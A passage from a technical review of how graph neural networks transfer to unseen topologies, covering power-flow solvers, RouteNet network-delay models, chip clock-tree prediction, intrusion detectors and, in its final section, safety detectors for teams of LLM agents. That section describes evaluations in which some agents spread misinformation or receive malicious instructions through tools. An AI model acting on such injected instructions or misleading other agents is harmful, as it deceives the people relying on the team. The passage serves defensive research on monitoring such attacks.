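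Consistent errors can also be misleading, because steady results give an operator no reason to be suspicious. Okoyomon and colleagues tested a model on variants of a 15-bus feeder, a small local grid, after training it on nine others. Its typical angle error was 7.2°, and the error varied by less than 0.05° across the middle half of the variants. Retraining the same model from a different random start often gave a very different error, so comparing several copies might reveal a problem that testing only one would miss.

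For ordinary power flow, an engineer can put the predicted voltages into the equations and see whether power balances, which takes much less time than solving them. This check isn't enough for optimal power flow, because a balanced dispatch can still be far more expensive than necessary. Confirming that the dispatch is cheap enough usually means running the solver that the model was supposed to replace.

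### Training on small grids for a 500-bus grid

Training on a large grid takes a lot of computation because a conventional solver has to produce the examples. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses from PF∆ and tested them zero-shot on the 500-bus grid. They compared four ways of improving the transfer.

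One was to replace the usual training loss with the power-balance loss, which is the average mismatch

L = (1/n) Σ √(Δp_i² + Δq_i²)

where n is the number of buses, and Δp_i and Δq_i are the active and reactive mismatches at bus i. This loss needs no solved examples, since the model only has to satisfy the equations. It substantially improved PowerFlowNet and GraphConv, a simpler message-passing network, which normally learn only to copy a solver's answers. It didn't help CANOS-PF, whose usual loss already includes a penalty for mismatch.

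Sanghi and colleagues also use the average mismatch as their test score, so some of the gain may come from training on the quantity being measured. Okoyomon and colleagues measured voltage errors and found no benefit from a physics-based loss beyond random variation between training runs. But they added the loss only in a final stage and with a very small weight, because training on it alone had given errors at least a hundred times larger. The two results don't contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether the loss makes voltage predictions on a new grid more accurate.

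The second method, branch perturbation, multiplies each line's electrical parameters by a random factor close to 1. PF∆ doesn't vary these parameters within a grid, so a model can rely too heavily on their exact values. Perturbation reduced CANOS-PF's mismatch on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% when the model was trained on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% when it was trained on all three small grids. PowerFlowNet also improved. GraphConv didn't improve significantly, as expected for a model that ignores line parameters.

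Models trained on all three small grids together did about as well as models trained on the 118-bus grid alone, and still worse than models trained on the 500-bus grid. Three grids are a very small sample of possible wirings, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from training on hundreds of grids.

Removing two more random lines or generators from each training case helped GraphConv but sometimes made CANOS-PF and PowerFlowNet worse. Sanghi and colleagues didn't check whether the resulting grids were connected or had a solution. If a removal cuts a load off from every generator, the model trains on a case where no prediction can make power balance at that load. Sanghi and colleagues suspect that such cases explain the inconsistent results, but they haven't tested this.

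The worst errors can also be far larger than the average. In one zero-shot test the mismatch averaged 17 per unit but reached 775 at the worst bus. Branch perturbation cut CANOS-PF's worst-bus mismatch to between a third and a half of what it was without perturbation. In the best version, it was almost as low as after training on the 500-bus grid itself. This comparison may make the transferred model look better than it is, because Sanghi and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for the 500-bus grid.

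### Longer reach and fine-tuning

Models may also fail because they don't pass information far enough across the grid. On a grid of 4,917 buses, only 0.07% of the entries in the admittance matrix are nonzero, but its inverse has no zero entries. Power supplied at one bus therefore affects the voltage at every other bus. GENCO's 12 layers reach at most 23 lines away, and 40% of the pairs of buses on this grid are farther apart than that.

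In *Building a Hierarchical Exchange into a Graph Neural Network for Power Flow*, Delle Femine, Garin Atxaga and colleagues (2026) replaced two of GENCO's layers with a step that gathers information at selected buses, exchanges it among them and sends it back to the whole grid. They trained the original and modified networks on three grids with 500, 2,000 and 4,917 buses. The reference score comes from predicting each bus's average voltage regardless of the loads.

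On new loads for the training grids, the best modified network had about half the reference error, while the original network had more than three times the reference error. On two unseen grids, no network beat the average:

| Unseen grid | Average voltage | Original network | Best modified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,022 buses | 1.3 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| 4,020 buses | 0.9 | 13.9 | 12.2 |

An error of 1 corresponds to typical errors of 1% in voltage magnitude and 1° in angle. The longer reach made a large difference on familiar grids but was far from enough on unseen ones.

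The average is a stronger reference than it may sound, because calculating it requires solved cases from the new grid, which an engineer who had never solved that grid wouldn't have. The networks used some of the same solved cases to scale their inputs, so their test wasn't strictly zero-shot either. They also trained for a much shorter time than the released versions of GENCO, and only on intact grids, so the results are better evidence about longer reach than about how well GENCO can perform.

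HH-MPNN, the model in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Arowolo and Cremer, 2025), combines message passing with a transformer that connects all parts of the grid, so its reach is not limited to nearby buses. It describes each bus's position by its electrical resistance to the others. Arowolo and Cremer pretrained the model on five grids of 14 to 500 buses and tested it on a 2,000-bus grid. The optimality gap is the percentage difference between the cost of the predicted dispatch and the lowest possible cost.

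| Training | Optimality gap on the 2,000-bus grid (%) |
|---|---|
| Five smaller grids only | 57.44 |
| 5% of the 2,000-bus training data only | 1.40 |
| Five smaller grids, then the same 5% | 0.47 |

Pretraining cut the final gap by about two-thirds, but the model needed fine-tuning to benefit from it on the new grid. Generating the roughly 15,000 solved cases for fine-tuning took 350 hours of processor time, compared with 6,300 hours for the full training set.

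HH-MPNN needed much less additional training to handle outages. After training only on intact grids, it had an optimality gap below 3% on most sets of single outages. The largest gap was 6.9%, on one version of the 118-bus grid. Adding the 100 outage cases with the highest operating costs to the training data reduced this gap to 1.4%. A few well-chosen outages may therefore reduce the gap more than many random ones, though Arowolo and Cremer didn't test 100 random outages for comparison.

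### Reconfigured feeders

Some of the best results come from distribution feeders, the local networks that carry power from a substation to customers. Operators often reconfigure them by opening and closing switches. *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Three-Phase Unbalanced Power Distribution Systems* (Wu, Scaglione and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph neural network trained on 1,000 configurations of a 123-bus feeder and tested on 200 new ones. The model estimated the voltage at every bus from meters at about 30% of them. Its typical error was 0.0074 per unit, about one-eighteenth that of the best competing model.

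The network receives a rough estimate of the voltages, calculated from the meter readings and a simplified physical model, and learns to correct it. It also receives the updated admittance matrix, which a utility may not have right after a change. The competing networks had errors of 0.13 to 0.29 per unit, which are very large for voltages that normally stay close to 1. Wu and colleagues don't include the rough estimate itself among the competitors, though it would have been a more demanding reference.

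Reconfiguring one feeder is an easier shift than moving to a new grid because the buses, lines and customers are largely those from training. A new configuration mostly recombines them, and closing a switch that was closed in some training configurations isn't like adding an unknown line, even if the other switches are set differently. The 200 test topologies were new, but they came from the same random process as the 1,000 training ones, so the result is an in-distribution score. In a review printed with the paper, Pareek similarly objects that different switch states on one feeder are not the same as a different feeder.

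Okoyomon and colleagues ran a harder test, using 3,000 power networks based on ten feeders and leaving out one whole feeder at a time. Typical errors were 3 to 11 times as large as with a random split of all the power networks. The neural network that was most accurate on familiar feeders had a typical voltage error of 0.0026 per unit on those feeders and 0.0158 on unseen ones. On unseen feeders, it was less accurate than the DC approximation, which predicts a voltage magnitude of 1 at every bus. LinDistFlow, a similar approximation designed for distribution feeders, had an error of 0.0010 in both settings and was more accurate than all the neural networks, even on familiar feeders. The neural networks weren't given the transformer settings that LinDistFlow uses, so missing inputs may account for part of their loss of accuracy on unseen feeders.

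## Computer networks: delay prediction on larger topologies

RouteNet, a family of graph neural networks that predict delays in computer networks, is the main reported case of a model that generalizes to much larger topologies. The 2025 version trained on networks of 5 to 8 nodes and had an average error of 5% to 7% on real topologies of up to 110 nodes. Much of this success probably comes from a formula built into the model. The larger networks also differed less from the training networks than their size suggests.

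### Flows, queues and links

A computer network carries data in packets, which routers pass from link to link. Packets that arrive faster than a link can send them wait in a queue, and the router drops any that don't fit. A flow is the traffic from one source to one destination. RouteNet receives the topology, the routing (each flow's path) and a description of each flow's traffic. It predicts each flow's average delay, its jitter (how much the delay varies) and its loss (the share of packets that never arrive).

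Packet-level simulators can calculate all three, but they are slow because they follow every packet. *RouteNet-Fermi* (Ferriol-Galmés, Paillisse and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating a network of 300 nodes took about eight hours, while its model needed 0.6 seconds for 110 nodes. Queueing theory is also fast, but its usual formulas assume that packets arrive independently, whereas real traffic comes in bursts.

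Delay is hard to predict because flows and links affect each other. Suppose flow A sends 2 Gb/s over a link with a capacity of 0.5 Gb/s, and then shares a 2 Gb/s link with flow B, which sends 0.5 Gb/s. The first link drops three-quarters of A's traffic, so the shared link carries only 1 Gb/s, half its capacity. If A crossed the two links in the opposite order, 2.5 Gb/s would arrive at the shared link, and B would lose packets too. A model must therefore account for the order of the links on each path.

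Delay prediction is easier than power flow in one respect. When a data link fails, RouteNet's input includes the new paths, whereas a power-flow model has to infer where the power goes after a line fails.

### A recurrent unit on every path

RouteNet-Fermi keeps a state of 32 numbers for every flow, every queue and every link. It updates them in eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. For each flow, a recurrent unit starts from the flow's state and processes the queues and links on its path in order. Its state after each hop becomes a message to the queue at that hop.
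2. Each queue adds up the messages from all the flows that pass through it, and a second recurrent unit updates the queue's state from this sum.
3. For each link, a third recurrent unit processes the states of the queues that feed it and updates the link's state.

RouteNet is therefore both a message-passing network, whose nodes are flows, queues and links, and a sequence model that runs along each path. It uses one set of weights for all flows, another for all queues and a third for all links, so it can run on any topology.

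Bernárdez, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2025), in *Ordered Topological Deep Learning*, compared RouteNet with other architectures. These are average percentage errors in delay on simulated data:

| Model | Same routing as in training | Different routing | Different topologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 12.3 | 1,150 | 125 |
| Recurrent network on each path | 10.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
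| Graph convolutional network | 2.9 | 16.7 | 36.9 |
| Standard message-passing network | 3.0 | 15.3 | 37.8 |
| RouteNet without path order | 15.0 | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| RouteNet with path order but no recurrent unit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| RouteNet | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The recurrent network receives the path but can't update a link's state based on the other flows that use that link. In the version of the standard message-passing network that Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues tested, the graph contained the routers and links but not the paths. Two routings on one topology therefore give that network the same input even though their correct delays differ, and more training can't fix this.

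RouteNet's advantage over the version without a recurrent unit comes mostly from path order. The recurrent unit adds little on this simulated data, but on measurements from real routers, the version without it had errors above 90% for two kinds of synthetic traffic, compared with less than 3% for RouteNet.

The last column probably doesn't involve larger networks. Its first two errors match those in the RouteNet-Fermi paper for a test that removes links one at a time until only a tree remains. The size of RouteNet's lead is also uncertain, because in that earlier paper a standard message-passing network had errors of 50% with new routing and 82% after link failures, more than twice those in the table. Several of RouteNet's designers worked on both papers.

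### From 14 nodes to 300

In *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for network modeling and optimization*, Rusek, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2019) trained the first RouteNet on a single 14-node network with about 100 routing schemes. Its predictions explained 97% of the variation in delay on an unseen 24-node network and 99% on one with 17 nodes. Rusek and colleagues expected good results only on topologies of similar size and connectivity, with similar routing and traffic. Every link also had to have the same capacity.

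An extended version of the model takes each link's capacity as an input. *RouteNet* (Rusek, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2019) trained this version on networks of 14, 24 and 50 nodes and tested it on the 17-node network. The model's average error in predicting delay was 2.5%, compared with 12.6% for queueing theory. The 17-node network's wiring was new to the model, but its size was within the training range.

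Larger networks usually have faster links, whose capacities may lie outside the training range. *RouteNet-Erlang* (Ferriol-Galmés, Rusek and colleagues, 2022) keeps the inputs within range by writing each capacity as a multiplier times a base capacity. In training, a 1 Gb/s link may appear as 10 × 100 Mb/s or as 1 × 1 Gb/s. A 10 Gb/s link in a larger network then becomes 10 × 1 Gb/s, and both numbers occurred in training. The training data still don't determine the output for this link, because they don't include that combination.

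RouteNet-Erlang was trained on networks of 25 to 50 nodes. Its average error was 4.5% on networks of 50 to 99 nodes and levelled off at about 10% on larger ones, up to 300 nodes. Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues point out that 10% is still better than queueing theory's 12.6%, but the queueing theory error was measured on a 17-node network with simpler traffic.

RouteNet-Fermi was tested on a much larger increase in network size. Its training set had 10,000 examples from networks of 5 to 10 nodes, and its test set had 1,000 examples from networks of 50 to 300 nodes. Its average error on the test set was 6.2%, rising to about 8% on 300-node networks, which are 30 times the size of the largest training networks.

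### Ratios as inputs and queue occupancy as output

RouteNet-Fermi replaces the capacity input with the link's load, which is the total traffic of the flows that use the link divided by its capacity. It also doesn't predict delay directly. For each hop i on a flow's path, it predicts the queue occupancy Qᵢ, the average number of bits that the router must send before the flow's own packet. A fixed formula then gives the delay:

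delay = Σ (Qᵢ + s) / cᵢ

Here, s is the flow's average packet size and cᵢ is the link's capacity. Five queued packets of 1,000 bits take 5 ms to send on a 1 Mb/s link and 0.5 ms on a 10 Mb/s link. The delay changes tenfold, but the occupancy is 5,000 bits in both cases.

The simplest model in queueing theory shows why load and occupancy belong together. With independent arrivals, randomly varying packet sizes and unlimited buffers, the average number of packets at a link is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load. At a load of 5/6, this is 5 packets, whatever the capacity:

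| | 1 Mb/s link | 10 Mb/s link |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.83 Mb/s | 8.3 Mb/s |
| Load | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average number of packets at the link | 5 | 5 |
| Time to send those packets | 5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Time to send the flow's own packet | 1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Delay | 6 ms | 0.6 ms |

A neural network that has learned how load relates to occupancy on slow links can therefore apply that relation to fast ones. Longer paths are also less of a problem, because the formula adds up the delay at each hop.

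Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With occupancy as the output but raw capacity as the input, the error on large networks was 17.6%, almost three times that of the full model. Using load as the input while predicting delay directly brought no significant improvement. That makes sense, because load alone doesn't determine delay. The two links in the table have the same load, and a model that isn't given their capacities could only infer those capacities from the traffic volumes.

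Their comparison also includes RouteNet-Erlang, which did poorly when trained on such small networks. They describe it as having neither feature, although according to its own paper it calculates delay from queue occupancy. One difference is that RouteNet-Erlang predicts a single occupancy per queue, while RouteNet-Fermi allows bursty and steady flows to encounter different occupancies in the same queue.

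With only 25 training examples, RouteNet-Fermi already had an average error of 11% on the large networks. This suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the formula and the architecture. The time spent sending the flow's own packet can be calculated without learning, and it makes up most of the delay in a lightly loaded network. Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues tested only versions of RouteNet on the large networks, arguing that alternatives such as queueing theory had already failed in other tests. Running the same formula with every queue empty, or with occupancies from queueing theory, would give a useful baseline.

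Occupancy stays in the same range only if buffer sizes do. Buffers held between 8,000 and 64,000 bits in the simulations, but in practice faster links often have larger buffers. The paper also describes a linear output layer, which doesn't force the predicted occupancy to stay between empty and full, as the correct occupancy must. The paper nevertheless states that the model can't predict a delay outside the range from empty to full queues.

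### RouteNet-Gauss on real topologies

*RouteNet-Gauss* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés et al., 2025) extended the model to traffic that changes over time and trained it on measurements from eight real routers. It divides time into short windows and carries the states of queues and routers from one window to the next. On synthetic traffic, its predictions of average delay differed from the measurements by 2.3% to 2.6%, compared with 54% to 56% for OMNeT++, a standard packet-level simulator.

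The evaluation on larger topologies used simulated data for both training and testing, because eight routers can't form a network of 110 nodes. The test networks came from the Topology Zoo, a collection of real network maps. The error stayed between 5% and 7% in every size range.

Güemes-Palau and colleagues argue that the source of the data doesn't affect the model's ability to generalise. This is plausible for how flows share a queue, but a simulator follows idealised rules much like those built into RouteNet's formula. Real routers evidently don't, since the simulator made large errors on the eight-router network. The 5% to 7% error was measured against a simulator, so the error on a real network of 110 routers could be quite different.

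A model can also have a low percentage error and still predict delay poorly on congested flows. On traffic based on real packet traces, in networks of at most eight routers, RouteNet-Gauss had an average percentage error of 13%, compared with 56% for the simulator. But RouteNet-Gauss had an R² of 0.08, compared with 0.94 for the simulator. For 90th-percentile delay, the simulator's absolute error was half that of RouteNet-Gauss.

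An example shows how the two measures can disagree so much. Suppose nine flows have a delay of 100 microseconds and one has a delay of 5,000. A model that predicts 100 for all ten has an average percentage error of 9.8%, but its R² is about −0.1, and it is wrong about the only flow an operator would worry about.

### How different the larger networks are

The 110-node network used to test RouteNet-Gauss had 14 times as many nodes as the training networks, but its paths were only slightly longer, with at most 6 routers compared with 5 in training. Güemes-Palau and colleagues explain that path length in many computer networks grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and that the model relies on having seen similar lengths in training. In a ring of 110 routers, the shortest path between opposite routers would have 55 links, so their test gives little evidence about such a network.

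The number of flows per link can grow much more. If every pair of nodes exchanges traffic in both directions, a network of 10 nodes has 90 flows and a network of 300 has 89,700, about 1,000 times as many. With the same average degree, the number of links grows only 30-fold, so the average link carries at least 33 times as many flows. Each queue adds up the messages from its flows, so a queue with many flows resembles the hubs that cause problems in other message-passing networks. Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues expect RouteNet-Fermi to generalise when about as many flows share each queue as in training. The recurrent units may help if this number grows, because they keep the states within a limited range even when the sums are large.

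RouteNet's designers also cite the transferability theorem of Ruiz and colleagues. The experiments are better evidence, because the theorem covers networks that average over neighbours in dense graphs, whereas RouteNet sums messages in sparse ones.

Other properties stayed within their training ranges. The large networks used to test RouteNet-Fermi came from a random generator with settings based on real topologies, and their traffic followed the same six patterns as in training. The model can't handle traffic patterns that were absent from training. In a separate test with real traffic data, after fine-tuning on 200 examples from one network, it had an average error of 5.7% across that network and three unseen ones.

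RouteNet-Gauss doesn't need a named traffic pattern, but it receives each flow's traffic in bits and packets per second rather than as ratios. Traffic much heavier than in training could therefore cause errors even on a familiar topology. The designers tested the model only on UDP traffic. Most internet traffic uses protocols such as TCP, which, unlike UDP, make the sender slow down when the network is congested. The designers also expect the model to need more training for routers from other manufacturers.

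### Evidence from other studies

The results on 110 and 300 nodes come from the teams that designed the models. Later work reports more mixed results, though it mostly tests other things. According to the survey *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (2026), further evaluation showed that the original RouteNet generalised poorly to larger topologies, higher link capacities and different packet sizes and traffic. This fits the limits its designers stated in 2019, several of which later versions of RouteNet address.

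*M3Net* (2025) reports that RouteNet-Fermi predicts delay well but not jitter or dropped packets, for which errors stayed high after the first few rounds of training. RouteNet-Fermi's designers had found average jitter errors of 4% to 15% in their own simulations, with the highest in congested networks. Percentage error is a harsh measure for dropped packets, since many flows lose few or none, but that doesn't explain the result for jitter. Part of the reason may be that the occupancy formula gives the delay directly, while the neural network has to learn jitter and loss with less help.

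*Toward Composable Network Digital Twins* (2026) extends the idea of reusable parts with a model that divides a network into small subgraphs of known types, applies a learned encoder to each, and combines the results along a route with a recurrent unit. On simulator data, it was more accurate than a graph neural network that processed the whole network at once, including on unseen scenarios. On six real topologies from the Topology Zoo, its average R² was 0.995. The method works only on networks that it can divide into the subgraph types it supports.

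## Chip designs, intrusion detection and teams of AI agents

RouteNet could rely on a formula that holds in every computer network, but many other models applied to new topologies can't. Models that predict clock timing on chips explained about 90% of the variation on familiar designs and at most 20% on an unfamiliar one. Researchers have rarely tested graph-based intrusion detectors with frozen weights on a second network, and differences in features and attacks between networks make the effect of topology hard to isolate. Detectors of unsafe behaviour in teams of AI agents worked well when trained on one of chains, trees or stars and tested on another, but poorly when trained on these and tested on random topologies.

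### Clock trees on an unseen chip

A chip's flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit, update when they receive a clock signal. After a design tool places the cells, it builds a tree of wires and buffers to distribute the signal. The signal should reach all the flip-flops at nearly the same time, and the difference in arrival times is called skew. A model that predicted skew from the placement could help engineers reject a bad placement before building the tree.

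*CTS-Bench* contains 486 placements of five designs, including a processor core and an encryption circuit, with ten clock trees for each placement. In each placement's graph, the nodes are cells and the edges are logical connections weighted by distance. Three standard graph neural networks predict skew, total power and wire length from the graph and the design tools' settings. They trained on four designs and made zero-shot predictions for the fifth, Zipdiv. *CTS-Bench* also tests coarsened graphs, which merge nearby cells and have about one-thirteenth as many nodes.

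| | R² on the four training designs | R² on Zipdiv |
|---|---|---|
| Full graphs | About 0.90 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Coarsened graphs | Often below 0 | Below 0, for example −2.23 |

An R² of −2.23 means that the squared error was 3.2 times that of always predicting the average. But the models with coarsened graphs often did worse than this baseline even on familiar designs, so a topology shift can't be the main reason for their failure. Their average errors are also hard to reconcile with their R² values. On familiar designs, coarsening raised the average error in skew only from 0.16 to 0.17, and in power and wire length from 0.06 to 0.10. If R² fell from 0.90 to below 0 on the same quantity, the squared error grew at least tenfold, which would require a few very large errors.

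The 0.90 for full graphs was probably measured on graphs that were also in training. *CTS-Bench* assigned 80% of the examples to training at random, and the ten examples from one placement differ only in the settings of the clock-tree tool. If the split ignored placements, the chance that a validation example had none of the other nine examples from its placement in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.2 may therefore be a drop that would occur on any new placement, even of a familiar design. Holding out whole placements would measure that drop.

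Pooling several designs can also raise R². Suppose the variance in power is 9 between designs and 1 within each design. A model that only identifies the design and predicts its average power explains 90% of the variance across the pooled designs, but none within a single design such as Zipdiv. Pooling wouldn't raise R² in this way if the targets were rescaled separately for each design.

Zipdiv's size may cause another problem. The networks average their final node states, and an average doesn't grow with the number of cells, whereas total power and wire length do. Levin and colleagues describe this mismatch between sums and averages.

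One held-out design is enough to refute the claim that these models work on any chip, but it can't show how well they work on a typical one. *CTS-Bench* held out Zipdiv because it is much smaller than the other designs and has a different structure, so the result is probably closer to a worst case than an average. Holding out each of the five designs in turn would give a better estimate of typical performance without any new data. Training another model on some of Zipdiv's placements would show whether Zipdiv is simply hard to predict.

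### Intrusion detectors on another network

An intrusion detector searches records of network traffic for attacks. Graph-based detectors treat machines as nodes and their communications as edges, and many give each edge an anomaly score. Some look for lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach others. The topology here is the pattern of which machines communicate with each other, so it can change from hour to hour even if the physical network stays the same.

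In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested five graph-based detectors on public datasets and on a sample of one day's traffic from a large company, to which they added three simulated attacks. On the company's traffic, the detectors found between 74% and 100% of the malicious edges, but in 16 of 18 tests, at most about 5% of the alarms were correct.

Wang and colleagues retrained each detector on the company's earlier traffic and tuned its settings on the test data, so these tests don't measure frozen transfer, and a frozen detector might well do worse. The low share of correct alarms also depends on how rare attacks are, so it can fall sharply on a new network simply because attacks are rarer there. In one test, the detector EULER flagged every malicious edge and 7% of the normal ones, and 4.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 0.35% of the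 edges were malicious. If 3.5% had been, about 34% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct.

Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025), in *REAL-IoT*, converted several datasets to a common format and tested three graph-based detectors on them. One detector, E-GraphSAGE, had an accuracy of 98.3% on one dataset, 64.0% on another and 67.5% on a merged dataset. The researchers split the merged data at random into training and test sets, so the 67.5% shows how well one model fits a mixture of networks, not how well it does on an unseen one. The exact scores are also uncertain. *REAL-IoT* gives E-GraphSAGE an F1 score (which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.884 on the merged data, while a poster by the same researchers, *Enhancing GNN Robustness for Network Intrusion Detection via Agent-based Analysis* (2025), gives 0.793.

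At least one result with frozen weights is encouraging. *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025) uses ULTRA, a model pretrained to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs. Without any training on network traffic, ULTRA outperformed ARGUS, a graph-based detector designed for lateral movement, on two benchmark datasets.

ULTRA receives information about the new network through a graph of that network's past connections. To score a connection, it estimates how likely the destination is given the source and how likely the source is given the destination, then bases the anomaly score on the lower probability. Connections already in the graph automatically score zero. A rule that flags every connection not seen before would have the same advantage, so it would be a useful baseline.

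### Separating topology from features and attacks

Detectors that don't use a graph also perform worse on other networks. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) found that F1 fell by an average of 56% for supervised detectors and 28% for unsupervised ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained three detectors based on decision trees on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of simulated attacks, and tested them on its 2018 successor, where their F1 scores were between 0.38 and 0.78. Missing neighbourhood patterns can't explain these results, because the detectors don't pass messages between machines. If a graph-based detector lost as much on the same data, topology wouldn't necessarily be the cause.

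Differences in attack types are one alternative explanation. The 2026 evaluation describes the two datasets as sharing attack types, but *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms in Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2022) reports that port scans make up 14% of the 2017 data and are absent in 2018, while bot attacks rise from 0.3% to 6%. The newer dataset also has more machines and operating systems.

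Detection can drop sharply on new types of attack, even on the same network. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data of CIC-IDS2017. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, detected 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing attempts when those families were left out. Results also varied greatly with the random seed. One transformer detected 88% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four.

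Features often change too. When *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, it could use only the seven features the two datasets shared. The detectors therefore had less information than in the same-dataset tests, which explains part of their lower accuracy.

Even the topology of a given network depends on how researchers process its records. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) compares three papers that use OpTC, a dataset from a simulated company network. Their graphs have 621, 814 and 1,114 nodes and between 7.8 million and 40.6 million traffic flows. Some include external addresses, and only one appears to merge addresses that belong to the same machine. A detector moved from one of these graphs to another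 would face a topology shift even though the underlying network is the same.

A change of topology can do little harm when the types of anomaly stay the same. *RIGEL* (2026) uses a graph neural network to diagnose faults in optical networks. After training on a 6-node network, it classified faults on a 14-node network with 98.9% accuracy and located them with an F1 of 0.907. However, both networks are very small, and diagnosing faults is a different task from detecting intrusions.

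There is even less evidence for sequence models. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 98.7% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 and 98.2% on an older dataset, and presents this as cross-dataset generalisation. The datasets use different attack categories, so these scores appear to come from training a separate model on each. *CyberGFM* (2026) trains a language model on random walks through a network's activity and flags connections to which the model assigns a low probability. It performed much better than earlier detectors, but success on several datasets doesn't show how a model trained on one network would perform on another.

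### Teams of AI agents with different wiring

Topology is easier to vary in a team of AI agents, because an experimenter can rerun the same tasks with different wiring. Each agent is a language model, and a directed edge means that one agent receives another's messages. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varies the wiring in this way with FGLGuard, a detector that several organisations can train together without sharing their records.

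FGLGuard converts each agent's messages into vectors and processes them with a two-layer graph attention network. It gives every agent a risk score, but the test uses only the score of the agent that gives the final answer. Another model labels each episode (one complete attempt at a task) as safe or unsafe. The test therefore measures how well FGLGuard recognises unsafe episodes, not how well it identifies compromised agents.

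Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 tasks with teams of four agents under each type of wiring. They trained one detector per type and tested it on 400 held-out tasks from every type. These are the ROC AUC scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Trained on | Random | Chain | Tree | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.704 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Chain | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Tree | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
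| Star | 0.569 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.880 |

The chain-trained detector's score dropped by 0.315 on random wiring. The detector trained on random wiring scored only 0.704 there, so 0.170 of the drop reflects the greater difficulty of random wiring and 0.145 reflects the shift from chains to random wiring. The detector trained on random wiring scored higher on all three fixed types than on random wiring, but 0.025 to 0.056 lower than the detectors trained on those types.

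Random wiring may be harder because it is so sparse. If each of the 12 possible directed edges occurs with probability 0.2, a team has 2.4 edges on average, and the agent that gives the final answer receives no messages in about half of the teams (0.8³ = 0.51). In those teams, FGLGuard has little evidence beyond that agent's own words. In separate tests with random wiring, the detector was retrained for each team size and scored 0.550 with three agents and 0.784 with eight. These scores fit the explanation, since larger teams have more edges per agent at the same edge probability.

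Scores fell by at most 0.027 in transfer among chains, trees and stars. With 400 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03, and there was only one training run per type, so these small differences may be noise. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 0.145 difference.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the easy transfer among fixed types that the remaining obstacle is a change in message content, not graph shape. The evidence for this is weak. If edge direction is ignored, every four-node tree is either a chain or a star, so the three fixed types cover only two shapes. Random wiring also includes isolated agents and varies between episodes. Changing the wiring also changes what the agents write, so the matrix can't separate the effects of shape and content. One way to separate them would be to give the detector the same recorded messages with different edges.

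### G-Safeguard's claim of transfer

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that their detector transfers easily to unseen topologies. It scores each agent after every round of messages and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. They trained it on graphs with edge densities from 0.2 to 1.0 and tested it on chains, trees, stars and random graphs.

Their main measure is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini agents on common-sense questions, where some agents spread misinformation:

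| Wiring | Opening round (%) | After three rounds, no detector (%) | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.1 | 45.9 | 27.5 |
| Tree | 29.1 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| Star | 29.1 | 48.8 | 29.1 |
| Random | 28.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |

G-Safeguard kept the share close to its opening value under every type of topology. But cutting every link after the opening round would presumably have had a similar effect without detecting anything, so these results are weak evidence that G-Safeguard flagged the right agents. In a different test, it identified attackers with an accuracy mostly above 75%, but labelling every agent as harmless would also be 75% accurate if a quarter of the agents were attackers.

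G-Safeguard's results are consistent with FGLGuard's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on random graphs of many densities and tested it on chains, trees and stars. This setup is similar to the top row of FGLGuard's matrix, where transfer also worked fairly well. They did not test the case where FGLGuard failed, which was training on one fixed type of graph and testing on random wiring.

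They also trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight agents and applied it to teams of 20 to 80. In the 80-agent team, 22.8% of agents were misbehaving after three rounds without G-Safeguard, compared with 2.2% with it. In the 65-agent team, the shares were 50.8% and 11.5%. The shares with G-Safeguard were again close to the starting ones (0.3% and 6.9%), so cutting every link between agents might have worked about as well.

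Changing the kind of task and attack may affect detection more than changing the wiring. Yu and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's detector on its original type of data, in which tools feed malicious instructions to agents. The detector scored 0.999 on held-out data of that type, but between 0.512 and 0.557 on the researchers' own tasks under all four types of wiring. Retraining the same architecture on those tasks raised its score on random wiring from 0.512 to 0.695.

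## Training methods meant to reduce the drop

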